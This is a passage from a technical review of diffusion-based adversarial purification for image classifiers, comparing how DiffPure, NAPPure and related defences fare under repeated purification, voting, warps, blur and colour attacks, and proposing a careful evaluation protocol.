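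Most early evaluations of diffusion purifiers purified the finished adversarial image only once. Wang, Fu and colleagues argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that this hides the risk of an attacker resubmitting the same image. They attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and purified each image ten times. For 46.3% of the images, some purifications led to the correct label and others to a wrong one, so the result of a single purification would depend on chance.

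They also proved that the problem is partly statistical. If an image has failure rate p, the chance that it fails in none of M submissions is (1 − p)^M. An unbiased estimate of this chance from N purifications exists only if N is at least M, because the expected value of anything computed from N trials is a polynomial in p of degree at most N, whereas (1 − p)^M has degree M. With fewer trials, the natural estimate tends to be too high. In the 20% example, the estimate from a single purification averages 80%, but the true chance of no failure in ten submissions is 11%.

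The paper calculates that testing with one purification overstated DiffPure's robustness to ten submissions by 17.9 percentage points. However, it gives the estimate as 41.7% and the true value as 59.6%. If these are robustness rates, the estimate was too low, so the figures are either in the wrong order or are failure rates.

Worst-case scoring also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. Wang and colleagues found that with DiffPure, 90.98% of purifications of these images were classified correctly, but only 76.56% of the images were classified correctly in all ten purifications. A worst-case score under attack should therefore appear next to a worst-case score without one, so that readers don't attribute the purifier's ordinary errors to the attack.

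### Worst-case and majority-vote results with accurate gradients

Kassis and colleagues combined repeated purification with their corrected gradients. They attacked a WideResNet-70-16 classifier on 256 CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, up to 100 steps and ten purifications per step. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Plain" is AutoAttack with exact gradients, and DiffAttack and DiffHammer are reimplementations that use the same gradient code.

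| Purifier | Attack | Worst-case | Majority-vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure | Plain | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP | Plain | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 7.81 | 25.39 |

In the BPDA rows, the scoring rule alone changes DiffPure's accuracy under the same weak attack from 33%, when one failure is enough, to 72%, when a majority has to fail. On ImageNet, with a WideResNet-50-2, a limit of 4/255 and eight purifications, plain AutoAttack left DiffPure with 12.11% worst-case and 29.69% majority-vote accuracy.

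These worst-case figures are harsher than a test of ten submissions and closer to what an attacker with unlimited tries could achieve. The attack checks ten purifications at every step and stops as soon as one fails, so an image counts as robust only if none of up to 1,000 purifications fails. An image with a failure rate of 0.5% throughout would almost certainly count as broken. Kassis and colleagues also compare these figures with the clean accuracy of a single purification, 89.06% for DiffPure, so the drop to 17.19% includes some of the ordinary errors that Wang and colleagues measured separately.

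Stopping early can also lower the majority-vote figures. A ten-way vote misclassifies an image with a 20% failure rate only 0.6% of the time, but if the attack holds a new vote at each of 100 steps, there is a 47% chance that at least one vote will be wrong. If the same image were submitted again later, the vote would nearly always classify it correctly. Du and colleagues avoid this error by saving each attacked image and purifying it afresh.

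Larger votes reduce the element of luck. The next table shows how accuracy in per cent changed with the number of purifications per step.

| Purifications | DiffPure, worst-case | DiffPure, vote | GDMP, worst-case | GDMP, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 | 5.47 | 32.81 |

Voting over 128 purifications raised accuracy even though the attacker used the same 128 runs to compute better gradients. Kassis and colleagues recommend voting as the standard way to deploy these purifiers, and found in further tests that the benefit stops growing at about 128 purifications.

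DiffPure's worst-case accuracy hardly changed between 10 and 128 purifications. The remaining 17.58% accuracy comes from 45 images, none of which failed in up to 12,800 purifications each during the attack. For those images, the defence did not depend on a favourable draw of noise, at least against this attack.

### Does DiffHammer beat plain gradients?

Wang and colleagues also proposed a new attack, because they think EOT averages gradients that shouldn't be averaged. Suppose half of the purifier's runs fail when the perturbation points in one direction, and the other half fail when it points in the opposite direction. The average gradient may then be close to zero, so the attack makes little progress. An attacker who concentrated on one half would break 50% of runs, which is enough if resubmission is allowed. They prove that averaging is the worse strategy when the two ideal perturbations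 are far enough apart.

DiffHammer tries to find the largest group of runs that a single perturbation can break. Each iteration does the following:

1. Purify the image N times and compute the classifier's gradient at each purified image, which is cheap because it doesn't go back through the purifier.
2. Look for one shift of the purified images that would fool the classifier in as many runs as possible, and give each run a weight according to how likely it would be to fail under that shift.
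3. Average the gradients using these weights.
4. Send the average back through one representative run, instead of through all N, and update the image.

The last step, called gradient grafting, saves most of the computation. At a limit of 4/255, DiffHammer came close to its best result against DiffPure within 26 iterations, whereas PGD with EOT took more than 110.

In the original results at 8/255, as Kassis and colleagues quote them, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's worst-case accuracy to 22.66%, while PGD with full gradients reduced it only to 36.91%. Kassis and colleagues attribute this advantage to faulty gradient code. They argue that with correct gradients, an ordinary attack can steer the whole purification process, so there is no fixed division into vulnerable and invulnerable runs. But their theorem doesn't settle this, because following the average gradient uphill can end at a compromise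 between two groups of runs, even if every gradient is exact.

Their measurements are better evidence, but the results are mixed. Corrected gradients improved both attacks, and DiffHammer still lowered DiffPure's worst-case accuracy further, to 10.16% compared with 17.19% for the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues call such differences random variation, but the gap is 18 images out of 256, which is more than two standard errors even when treating the two results as independent samples. On GDMP, DiffHammer had no worst-case advantage. Under majority voting, it succeeded on three more images than the plain attack on DiffPure and 22 fewer on GDMP.

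One explanation is that DiffHammer concentrates on a group of runs, as Wang and colleagues designed it to do. This helps when the attacker needs to succeed in only one run, but it can waste effort when the attacker has to succeed in more than half of them. The plain attack therefore looks like the better choice for testing a vote. For testing resubmission, it makes sense to run both attacks and count an image as broken if either succeeds.

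### Is randomness real protection?

Nie and colleagues compared DiffPure with a version whose reverse process is deterministic, so that only the noise added at the start is random. On CIFAR-10, the deterministic version had higher clean accuracy (90.79% versus 89.02%) but much lower accuracy under AutoAttack (39.86% versus 70.64%). They suggest that it is less robust because it has much less randomness.

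This comparison probably exaggerates the value of randomness. The 70.64% was measured with adjoint gradients, and stronger attacks have since lowered it to between 43% and 49%, which closes most of the gap. The deterministic process also removes less of the perturbation. In the Gaussian example from the theory of purification, the random reverse process keeps a fraction k of the perturbation, while the deterministic process keeps √k, which is larger. Along a direction in which clean images hardly vary (s = 0.01), at t* = 0.1, the deterministic process keeps 28% of the perturbation and the random one keeps 8%. The deterministic version would therefore be easier to attack even if the attacker had perfect gradients for both.

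Nie and colleagues also tried drawing t* at random on each run, which did not clearly change robust accuracy. It was 70.64% with t* fixed, 72.14% (±1.45 points) with t* drawn from 0.085 to 0.115, and 69.21% (±2.74 points) with t* drawn from 0.075 to 0.125.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) made the purifier deterministic by fixing its random numbers. They let the attacker work against that exact version, then tested the attacked image with the same numbers. They used discrete-step diffusion purifiers similar to DiffPure, with the usual perturbation limits.

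| Test | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no averaging | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Random noise, EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Fixed noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

The ImageNet attacks used BPDA, so even the 29.5% accuracy is probably too high. Liu and Wei cite a similar test by another group that left accuracy at 16.8%.

They conclude that most of the apparent robustness is gradient masking (also called gradient obfuscation) and that EOT is really a transfer attack, because it optimizes an image against the average of many purifiers and the image then goes through one new random purifier. EOT's perturbations had an average correlation of only 0.17 with those computed for one fixed set of noise. Perturbations computed for two different fixed sets had a correlation of 0.08.

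Their description of EOT is fair, but the low correlations don't show that gradients are hiding adversarial examples. An image made for one set of noise often isn't adversarial for the next. In Liu and Wei's own tests, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 77.4% when images were made for one fixed set and the purifier used another. If the defender draws new noise in secret, the attacker can't know it in advance, and an image that works for nearly all noise may not exist. The 23.7% applies to a system whose noise the attacker can predict, such as one that always starts from the same random seed. Some of the gap comes from a weak attack, since 59.3% is well above DiffPure's accuracy under the best EOT attacks.

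In the same experiments, purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals, increasing the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. With the noise fixed, it also shrank a cloud of slightly different images from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. The purifier moves an image's whole neighbourhood to a location that depends on the noise, and shrinks it. This shrinking makes it harder for a small perturbation to reach a region with a different label.

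In the fixed-noise tests, the processes that shrank small differences more also had higher accuracy. A deterministic reverse process shrank them to 28% of their size and kept 10.9% accuracy. The standard random process shrank them to 23% and kept 23.7% accuracy, and a variant that skipped the initial noising shrank them to about 20% and kept 34.9%. This agrees with the Gaussian calculation and means that the noisier process keeps an advantage even when the attacker knows the noise.

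A vote over many purifications is a fairer test of what fresh noise adds. With enough runs, the result is almost deterministic, and EOT estimates the gradient of something close to the system the attacker has to beat. Kassis and colleagues report 47.72% accuracy for a 128-way vote, about twice the fixed-noise accuracy, although the purifiers and classifiers differ. Randomized smoothing also gets its guarantee from averaging over noise. Randomness therefore seems to protect against Lp-bounded attacks when the system averages over it, but Kassis and colleagues' low-frequency attack, which has no Lp limit, defeats the vote too.

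### Defences that add more noise

Some newer work on purification treats extra randomness as an improvement in itself. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a purifier that estimates the clean image at each denoising step, then adds noise again for the next step. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of that noise is new. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose steadily as the setting increased, and the proposed method uses only new noise.

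Zhang and colleagues say the random path is harder for an attack to predict. That may be true, but new noise also overwrites more of the input, so the perturbation has less influence on the result. Their experiment can't separate these effects. Repeating it with fixed noise would show how much of the gain remains when the attack can predict the path.

*NADD* (January 2026) adds more noise both at the start and during denoising. That much noise would normally change what the picture shows, so a correction step steers the result into a ring around the input, neither too far from it nor too close. The lower limit is there because attacked images tend to lie near the classifier's decision boundary, so a purified image that stayed very close to the input could easily end up on the wrong side. On ImageNet, NADD reached 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous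 best result the paper cites.

The paper states that its method doesn't rely on gradient obfuscation. The method needs only 29 denoising steps on ImageNet, few enough to compute full gradients with ordinary backpropagation, so it avoids the problems of the adjoint method. But the paper conjectures that extra noise is important for "deceiving white-box attacks". If the noise protects the model by making the attacker's gradient estimates less accurate, more EOT runs should lower the model's accuracy under attack.

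The 44.23% is most likely a single-purification accuracy, because the paper's comparison of running times lists one purification run per image. It should therefore not be compared with Kassis and colleagues' worst-case figures, which allow many tries. With a noisier purifier, more images may well be classified correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others, and an attack can succeed on those images through resubmission. Worst-case and majority-vote results for NADD would show whether it still leads under either kind of scoring.

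### Voting against a colour change

Averaging over noise helps only if the attacker's change disappears, or at least stops working, in some of the runs. In the Gaussian example, suppose an attacker brightens every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is a push of 10 along the direction of overall brightness. At t* = 0.1, the purified picture keeps 9.99 of that push on average, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.48, so no run comes close to removing the change. For a fine pattern with s = 0.01 and a push of 0.1, the purified picture keeps 0.008 on average, and the run-to-run variation of about 0.1 is much larger than what is left.

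If an attack turns a bus blue and it stays blue in all 128 purifications, voting may not help, because the classifier can make the same mistake each time. This is consistent with Liu and Wei's finding that purification shrinks changes that move an image away from the range of natural images but largely preserves changes within that range, though they didn't test colour attacks. NADD's ring wouldn't help either, since it keeps the result close to an input that is already blue.

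Voting might still help against a colour attack that stops as soon as the label changes, since new fine detail could restore the correct label in most runs. But if the attacker continues until the classifier is wrong in nearly every run, voting makes the defence worse than a single purification, because the failure rate is above one half.

Scoring matters just as much for attacks that use no gradients. Hosseini and Poovendran's random colour search makes up to 1,000 attempts and stops at the first wrong label. Suppose a system with a purifier gets an image wrong in 1% of purifications without any attack. The search would almost certainly find a wrong label for that image, even if the colour changes had no effect. To find out whether they had an effect, the tester would have to save the recoloured image, purify it many more times with new noise, and compare its failure rate with that of the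 original photograph.

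## White-box attacks that warp, blur or smoothly alter the image

A few white-box tests of diffusion purifiers use attacks with no Lp limit. These attacks warp the image, blur it, cover part of it or smoothly change its pixel values. None of them makes a semantic change such as turning a red bus blue, but they are closer to semantic attacks than faint pixel patterns are, because they can change pixel values a great deal and still leave the object recognizable.

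### Warping with StAdv

StAdv moves pixels instead of adding a pattern. For each position (j, k), the attacker chooses two numbers, u and v, and the warped image takes its value from the point (j + u, k + v) of the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the new value is a weighted average of the four pixels around it:

x′(j, k) = Σ x(j′, k′) · (1 − |j + u − j′|) · (1 − |k + v − k′|)

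With u = 0 and v = 0.3, a pixel keeps 70% of its own value and takes 30% from its neighbour. This changes nothing in an evenly coloured area, but at a sharp edge between black and white it changes the pixel's value by 77 on the 0-to-255 scale, nearly ten times an 8/255 limit. A warp can only mix colours that are already next to each other, so it can't recolour an object.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against StAdv on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 and t* = 0.125, and compared the results with published ones for adversarially trained classifiers. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PAT (perceptual adversarial training) trains a classifier on attacked images that stay visually close to the originals.

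| Defence | Unattacked | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L-infinity attacks | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Trained on StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| PAT | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure did about as well against StAdv as a classifier trained on that attack, and far better than classifiers trained on Lp-bounded attacks. This is the best evidence in the original paper that purification helps against attacks without an Lp limit. But the comparison favours DiffPure, because an attacker can differentiate exactly through an ordinary classifier, whereas Nie and colleagues attacked DiffPure with adjoint gradients and tested each finished image with only one purification run. Better gradients later lowered DiffPure's accuracy under L-infinity attacks by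 about 24 points. A warping attack depends on the same gradients, because it combines how the error depends on each pixel of the warped image with how each pixel depends on u and v.

StAdv also needed more noise, with DiffPure's accuracy peaking at t* = 0.15, compared with 0.075 for L-infinity attacks. Nie and colleagues infer that StAdv changes images the most, since a stronger perturbation takes more noise to smooth out. But in the Gaussian example, the fraction of a change that survives doesn't depend on its size, so there may be another reason. Photographs differ a lot in where their edges lie, so a slightly shifted edge may fall within the normal variation that the purifier tends to preserve. In that example, along a direction with a variance of 0.1, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.15 cuts the surviving fraction from 60% to 27%.

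Kassis and colleagues later ran StAdv with exact gradients and found that it could defeat every purified system they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even under a majority vote. Their result makes the 55.0% look too high but doesn't directly replace it, because they give no accuracy figures and used StAdv's default settings, which may allow larger warps than Nie and colleagues allowed.

Kassis and colleagues still rejected StAdv as a practical attack on ImageNet because the warps needed to win a vote visibly damaged the photographs, and gentler settings made the attack fail. The damage was hard to notice on CIFAR-10, where the 32-by-32-pixel images are already blurry. For a semantic attack, visible damage matters only if it hides the object, and they did not test whether people could still name the objects.

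### DiffPure against blur, patches and larger warps

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, compared four kinds of attack on the same purifiers. They used 512 test images each from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs in 43 classes, and gave DiffPure a newer diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 the attacks were:

- **Added noise:** the usual L-infinity perturbation of up to 8/255.
- **Patch:** a square of 7 by 7 pixels in the centre of the picture, with any pattern the attacker likes.
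- **Blur:** each pixel becomes a weighted average of the 5-by-5 block around it. The attacker chooses the 25 weights, each within 0.025 of an even 0.04.
- **Warp:** a displacement of up to 3 pixels, smoothed so that neighbouring pixels move together.

The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training and the standard version of NAPPure (Nan and colleagues' own defence) have a separate model or setting for each kind of attack, so their accuracy on unattacked images varies.

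| Defence | Unattacked | Added noise | Patch | Blur | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.68 | 0.00 | 10.74 | 9.57 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training | 74.22–87.30 | 35.35 | 76.37 | 20.11 | 14.25 |
| DiffPure | 89.26 | 79.10 | 69.73 | 59.38 | 23.06 |
| NAPPure | 84.38–91.92 | 82.81 | 76.75 | 66.40 | 48.24 |
| NAPPure-joint | 87.30 | 76.56 | 76.37 | 60.54 | 25.39 |

DiffPure kept most of its accuracy against added noise but lost about three quarters of it against warps. Results were similar on the traffic signs and ImageNet, where its accuracy under warping was 21.88% and 7.81%. Nan and colleagues argue that a warp, if treated as added noise, is so large that the warped image could have come from clean images of several different classes. A purifier that assumes added noise may then produce an image from the wrong class.

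The warp figure on CIFAR-10 is much lower than the 55.0% that Nie and colleagues measured with StAdv. The most likely reason is that these warps were larger, since a shift of 3 pixels is almost a tenth of the image's width. Nan and colleagues chose limits meant to keep the object recognizable but don't report having people check the labels.

In the blur attack, every weight must lie between 0.015 and 0.065, so the attacker can't leave the picture sharp, and some of the errors would occur with a plain, even blur. Without a measurement of the errors an even blur causes, it isn't clear how much the attacker's choice of weights adds.

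### How NAPPure estimates the image and the change together

NAPPure assumes that the defender knows which kind of transformation the attacker used but not its settings. Call the transformation f, its settings ε, the clean image x and the received image x_adv. NAPPure looks for the most probable combination of image and settings, which means maximizing

log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x_adv | x, ε)

The first term favours realistic images, the second favours mild transformations, and the third requires the estimated image, once transformed, to match what arrived. In practice, NAPPure minimizes this loss:

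E‖D(x + σn) − x‖² + λ₁ φ(ε) + λ₂ ‖x_adv − f(x, ε)‖²

D is the diffusion model's denoiser, n is Gaussian noise of size σ, and φ measures how far the settings are from doing nothing. If the denoiser returns a noisy copy of x almost to x itself, the model regards x as a likely image. The procedure is:

1. Start with x equal to the received image and with settings that leave an image unchanged, such as zero displacement everywhere.
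2. Add noise to x, denoise it, and adjust x to reduce the first and third parts of the loss.
3. Adjust ε to reduce the second and third parts.
4. Repeat, usually 500 times, and give the final x to the classifier.

Suppose an attacker warps an image of a round traffic sign so that the sign looks slightly bent. DiffPure can only add noise to the image and denoise it, which may leave the bend in place. NAPPure can make the sign round again and treat the bend as a separate displacement, because a mildly warped image of a round sign is a more probable explanation than a sign that really is bent.

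When the transformation is simple addition and every perturbation is equally probable, the objective reduces to maximizing log p(x). Nan and colleagues point out that an earlier purifier, LM, maximizes the same quantity. They argue that standard purification implicitly assumes that the attack adds something to the image. This qualifies the common claim that purification works without assumptions about the attacker.

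### How much NAPPure depends on knowing the attack

On CIFAR-10, NAPPure had 48.24% accuracy against warps, about twice DiffPure's. Most of that advantage came from specifying in advance that the attack was a warp. NAPPure-joint combines all four transformations and learns how much of each to apply, so it only requires that the attack be one of the four or a mixture of them. Its accuracy against warps was 25.39%, which is 2 points above DiffPure's and within the sampling error for 512 images. On the traffic signs, NAPPure-joint kept more of the gain, scoring 37.37% compared with 21.88% for DiffPure and 51.37% for NAPPure.

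When Nan and colleagues applied weaker versions of all four changes to the same traffic sign, NAPPure-joint scored highest, at 54.49%. A version of NAPPure that chains the transformations scored 37.10%, and DiffPure scored 30.00%.

The defender also has to set λ₁ and λ₂, and the right values depend on the attack. In tests with warped traffic signs, accuracy ranged from 4% to 57% across the combinations tried. If λ₁ is too high, the method doesn't allow a warp large enough to explain the picture, and if it is too low, the method introduces warps of its own. Knowing the attack's exact size matters less. With the same patch setting, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 74.22% to 67.97% when the patch grew from 7 by 7 to 9 by 9 pixels. For blur, Nan and colleagues say the method works as long as the attacker's block of pixels is no larger than the defender's.

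On ImageNet, either NAPPure's gains were smaller or accuracy was low throughout. NAPPure scored 21.48% against both warps and blur, and its blur score was less than one percentage point above DiffPure's.

### Did the attack go through the defence?

Nan and colleagues describe their attack as white-box for each defence. They used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and refer to this objective:

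maximize L( c( f(x, ε) ), y )

Here c is the classifier and y is the true label. The purifier doesn't appear in the formula, so taken literally, this is an attack on the classifier alone. The symbol c might stand for the whole defended system, but the paper doesn't say how the attack computed gradients through a purifier or whether it averaged them over several runs.

The results suggest that the gradients were poor or missing. DiffPure's 79.10% accuracy against added noise is close to the 80% to 81% that other groups measured with BPDA, whereas attacks with good gradients reduce it to below 50%. The newer diffusion model could explain part of the difference, but probably not 30 points. NAPPure's own figures also suggest poor gradients. When Nan and colleagues tuned NAPPure on warped traffic signs made against the undefended classifier, its best accuracy was 57%. The main test, on different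 images, gave 51.37%, but a real white-box attack would normally do much more damage than a transferred one.

NAPPure would also be hard to differentiate through. Each of its 500 steps uses the gradient of a loss, so an attack that backpropagates through it needs second derivatives, as with MimicDiffusion.

Better gradients could only lower DiffPure's 23.06% against warps, so it would still be weak there. NAPPure's 48.24% is also only an upper bound, and its lead over DiffPure might shrink or disappear under an attack that goes through all 500 steps.

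### Could the same idea undo a colour change?

Nan and colleagues say their framework extends to any transformation for which you can supply a formula, a penalty and a setting that leaves the image unchanged. Recolouring fits this description. *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), which introduced ReColorAdv, applies a single function g to every pixel, so a pixel of colour c becomes g(c) wherever it is in the image. Setting g(c) = c leaves the image unchanged, and the penalty could measure how far g moves the colours on average.

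But NAPPure works only if the altered image is less plausible than the original. A bent sign meets this condition because a round sign is more plausible, but a blue bus is about as plausible as a red one. If an attack turns a red bus blue, NAPPure can keep the blue image and estimate no colour change, which gives a perfect match and zero penalty. Restoring the red would add a penalty for the large colour change without making the image more plausible, so NAPPure would return the blue bus.

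A colour version of NAPPure could still help when the recolouring leaves evidence elsewhere in the picture. Because ReColorAdv applies one function to the whole image, turning a red bus blue would also turn a red stop sign beside it blue. Blue stop signs are rare, so recolouring might then be the more probable explanation. An attacker could avoid this problem by recolouring only the bus. The method would also sometimes wrongly recolour genuine photographs with unusual colours, much as the warp version of NAPPure lowered accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures to 84.38%, about 5 points below DiffPure.

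### Smooth changes with a perceptual limit

Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, because the purifier's noise can easily mask conventional attacks, which change each pixel separately from its neighbours. They adapted a watermark-removal method that passes the image through a series of filters. Each filter replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and the attacker can adjust the weights separately at every point. The attacker can also change pixel values directly, but the filters then spread those changes over the neighbouring pixels.

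The attack has to keep the altered image within an LPIPS distance of 0.05 from the original, with no Lp limit. LPIPS compares the responses that two images produce inside a pretrained network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Kassis and colleagues chose it because earlier work had already established a threshold, so they didn't need to run a new user study.

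They optimized the attack through the purifier with exact gradients and scored it by majority vote over 128 purifications on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. The table compares it with their L-infinity attack on DiffPure, scored with the same number of votes. All figures are percent accuracy.

| Images and classifier | Unattacked | L-infinity attack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.19 | 47.72 | 3.13 |
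| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | 77.02 | 29.69 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet, DeiT-S | 77.34 | 32.81 | 0.00 |

Accuracy was also 0% with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and 2.73% with a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. With the guided purifier GDMP, accuracy never exceeded 0.39%. Adversarial training didn't help either. An adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10, apparently placed behind DiffPure, classified 2 of 256 images correctly (0.78%).

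These results are what the Gaussian example would lead one to expect, since neither denoising nor voting removes a smooth change there.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate smoothness as the cause. Kassis and colleagues note that low-frequency perturbations can be larger before people notice them, but they don't report how large theirs were in pixel terms. The attack may have succeeded partly because it changed the images more than an 8/255 limit permits. It also fits this explanation that the adversarially trained classifier failed, since such training usually covers only perturbations up to a fixed size. A better comparison would test smooth and unsmoothed attacks against the same purifier, under the same L2 limit.

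Some evidence suggests that smooth changes don't always fool a model after purification. Lin and colleagues tested DC-4 on shop pages, using eight perturbations of up to 64/255 per page, five of them low-frequency and all made without knowledge of the purifier. With DC-4, the model still made the right choice on 85.0% of pages, counting the most damaging of the eight. If the low-frequency changes survived purification, many of them no longer fooled the model, perhaps because the purifier altered other details they relied on. An attacker who optimizes through the purifier can account for those alterations.

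### Why this is still not a test of large colour changes

An LPIPS limit of 0.05 keeps the altered image looking almost the same as the original. Turning a red bus blue or adding eyeglasses to a face would very probably exceed that limit. The low-frequency attack makes much subtler changes than these, and DiffPure fails against them.

DiffPure may not fail equally against every semantic attack, because many of them give the attacker less freedom. A smooth attack that could only change the colour of whole 4-by-4-pixel blocks in a CIFAR-10 picture would still have 192 adjustable numbers, one for each of three colour channels in 64 blocks. Hosseini and Poovendran's colour attack has two, one for hue and one for saturation. Even if purification preserves both perfectly, for some photographs no combination of them will fool the classifier.

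The result is more relevant to attacks that can repaint each region separately, such as the colourization attack of Bhattad and colleagues. Such an attack could make many of the same smooth changes without an LPIPS limit. DiffPure is probably weak against it, but this is an inference from the result for a different attack.

### The missing experiment

The preprint literature seems to contain no white-box attack that optimizes through a diffusion purifier to recolour an image, change its texture or edit an attribute. Chen and Lu recoloured photographs without trying to fool any model, and other groups ran semantic attacks through DiffPure without using its gradients. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of diffusion-based attacks and defences, describes adaptive attacks on DiffPure that differentiate through the denoising chain. But it classes an attack that edits facial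 expressions as grey-box, meaning the attacker used a substitute for the target model or had access to only part of it.

The nearest match is Diff-PGD, introduced in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) to make attacked images look more realistic. Each step noises the current image, denoises it and computes the classifier's error on the result. It then differentiates through the denoising and updates the current image within an L-infinity limit. To save memory, the method uses as few as four denoising steps. Diff-PGD is essentially an adaptive attack on DiffPure, though the L-infinity limit makes the basic version Lp-bounded.

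Diff-PGD also has a version that changes an image's style. It first gives a chosen region the texture of a reference picture, without using the classifier, and then runs the ordinary attack on the restyled image. The texture change can be large and obvious, but only the perturbation added afterwards is optimized to cause an error. Xue and colleagues separate the stages because optimizing style and error together is unstable and needs careful balancing. An adaptive texture attack would have to optimize the texture itself against the purifier and classifier.

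### What a sound test would need

The evaluator first has to say exactly what the attacker may change and by how much. "Any natural-looking edit" is too vague, because two groups could follow it and run completely different attacks. Three precise versions for colour would be:

- one hue rotation and one saturation shift for the whole image;
- one smooth colour function for the whole image, as in ReColorAdv, with a limit on how far it can move any colour;
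- a separate colour function for the main object, with everything else fixed.

An attribute attack could similarly specify the generative model and the settings the attacker may adjust. In every case, a white-box attacker should know the purifier, the classifier and how the system combines several purifications, but not the random noise the system will draw next.

The evaluator doesn't need gradients for the two-number attack, which changes only hue and saturation. Rotating the hue in steps of 10 degrees gives 36 options, and combining these with five saturation levels gives 180 versions of each image. Purifying each version 20 times takes 3,600 runs per image and shows which colours cause errors most often. This search could miss a narrow range of colours that cause errors between two steps.

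The richer attacks do need gradients. If θ stands for the settings of the colour function g, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂x′ᵢ) · (∂g(cᵢ)/∂θ)

where the sum runs over all pixels, cᵢ is the original colour of pixel i and x′ᵢ its new colour. The first factor has to pass through the whole purifier, including any guidance. There is a simple check on the code. With the noise fixed, the evaluator changes one colour setting slightly, runs the system again and compares the change in the error with the change that the gradient predicts.

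The attack also has to run for long enough. *ADBM* criticizes an earlier attack on DiffPure for using too few iterations or EOT samples, even though it had full gradients. Besides the usual convergence checks, restarts from several different colours are especially useful here, because the attack may have to pass through several harmless colours before it reaches one that fools the classifier.

The evaluator then purifies the finished images afresh and reports single-purification, worst-case and majority-vote accuracy. Several comparisons help to locate the cause of any errors:

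| Images given to the system | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Unattacked, no purifier | The classifier's ordinary errors |
| Unattacked, purified | Errors that purification causes by itself |
| Random colours within the limit, purified | Errors from unusual colours without an attacker |
| Attack on the classifier, no purifier | How effective the colour attack is without a defence |
| The same attacked images, purified | Accuracy against an attacker who ignores the purifier |
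| Attack on the whole system, purified | Accuracy against an attacker who takes it into account |

A classifier trained on recoloured images would be a useful competitor, as long as it faces an equally strong attack.

People should label the attacked images without seeing the originals or knowing the expected answer. Lin and colleagues ran a similar check on their altered product photographs, with two annotators classifying 200 attacked and 100 clean photographs. The annotators were at least as accurate on the attacked photographs as on the clean ones, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.90 out of 1.

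Suppose the system classifies 500 images correctly before the attack and gets 300 of them wrong afterwards, but people confirm that only 240 of those 300 still show the true class. Robust accuracy is then 52% rather than 40%, because the other 60 attacks may have changed the object itself and so don't count as successes. The evaluator should rerun those 60 with a tighter limit, since a milder change might fool the classifier and keep the true class.

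Human labels for the purified images would also be useful, because they would test the claim by Kassis and colleagues that attacks on purification mainly exploit the diffusion model and not the classifier. If people still see a bus where the classifier outputs another label, the purifier has preserved the object and the classifier has failed. If they see another object, the purifier has changed the content.

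A last measurement needs neither labels nor an attack on the classifier. Let m(x) be the average of many purified versions of the original image, and m(x′) the same average for the recoloured one. The fraction of the colour change that survives is

k̂ = ⟨m(x′) − m(x), x′ − x⟩ / ‖x′ − x‖²

where the angle brackets multiply matching pixel values and add up the results. A value near 1 means that the purifier leaves the change in place, and a value near 0 means that it removes it. The Gaussian example predicts a value close to 1 for broad, plausible colour changes at the usual noise levels. If the measured value were close to 1 and the colour attack still failed, the classifier would be resisting the new colour without much help from the purifier.

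## What purification costs to run and to test

Researchers have to purify each image many times to measure how much of a colour change survives, and a white-box attack can require thousands of purifications per image. The time and compute needed for one purification therefore determine where people can use the defence and how well researchers can test it.

### Running time and clean accuracy

Nie and colleagues timed DiffPure on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017. A ResNet-50 classified one ImageNet photograph in 0.062 seconds. Purifying the photograph first increased the total time to 11.13 seconds at t* = 0.1 (179 times as long) and 17.14 seconds at t* = 0.15 (276 times as long).

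Purification time grows in proportion to t* because the solver always moves in steps of 0.001. It takes 100 steps from t* = 0.1 and 150 from t* = 0.15. Each step is one pass through the diffusion network, which takes about 0.11 seconds. Adding noise at the start takes almost no time.

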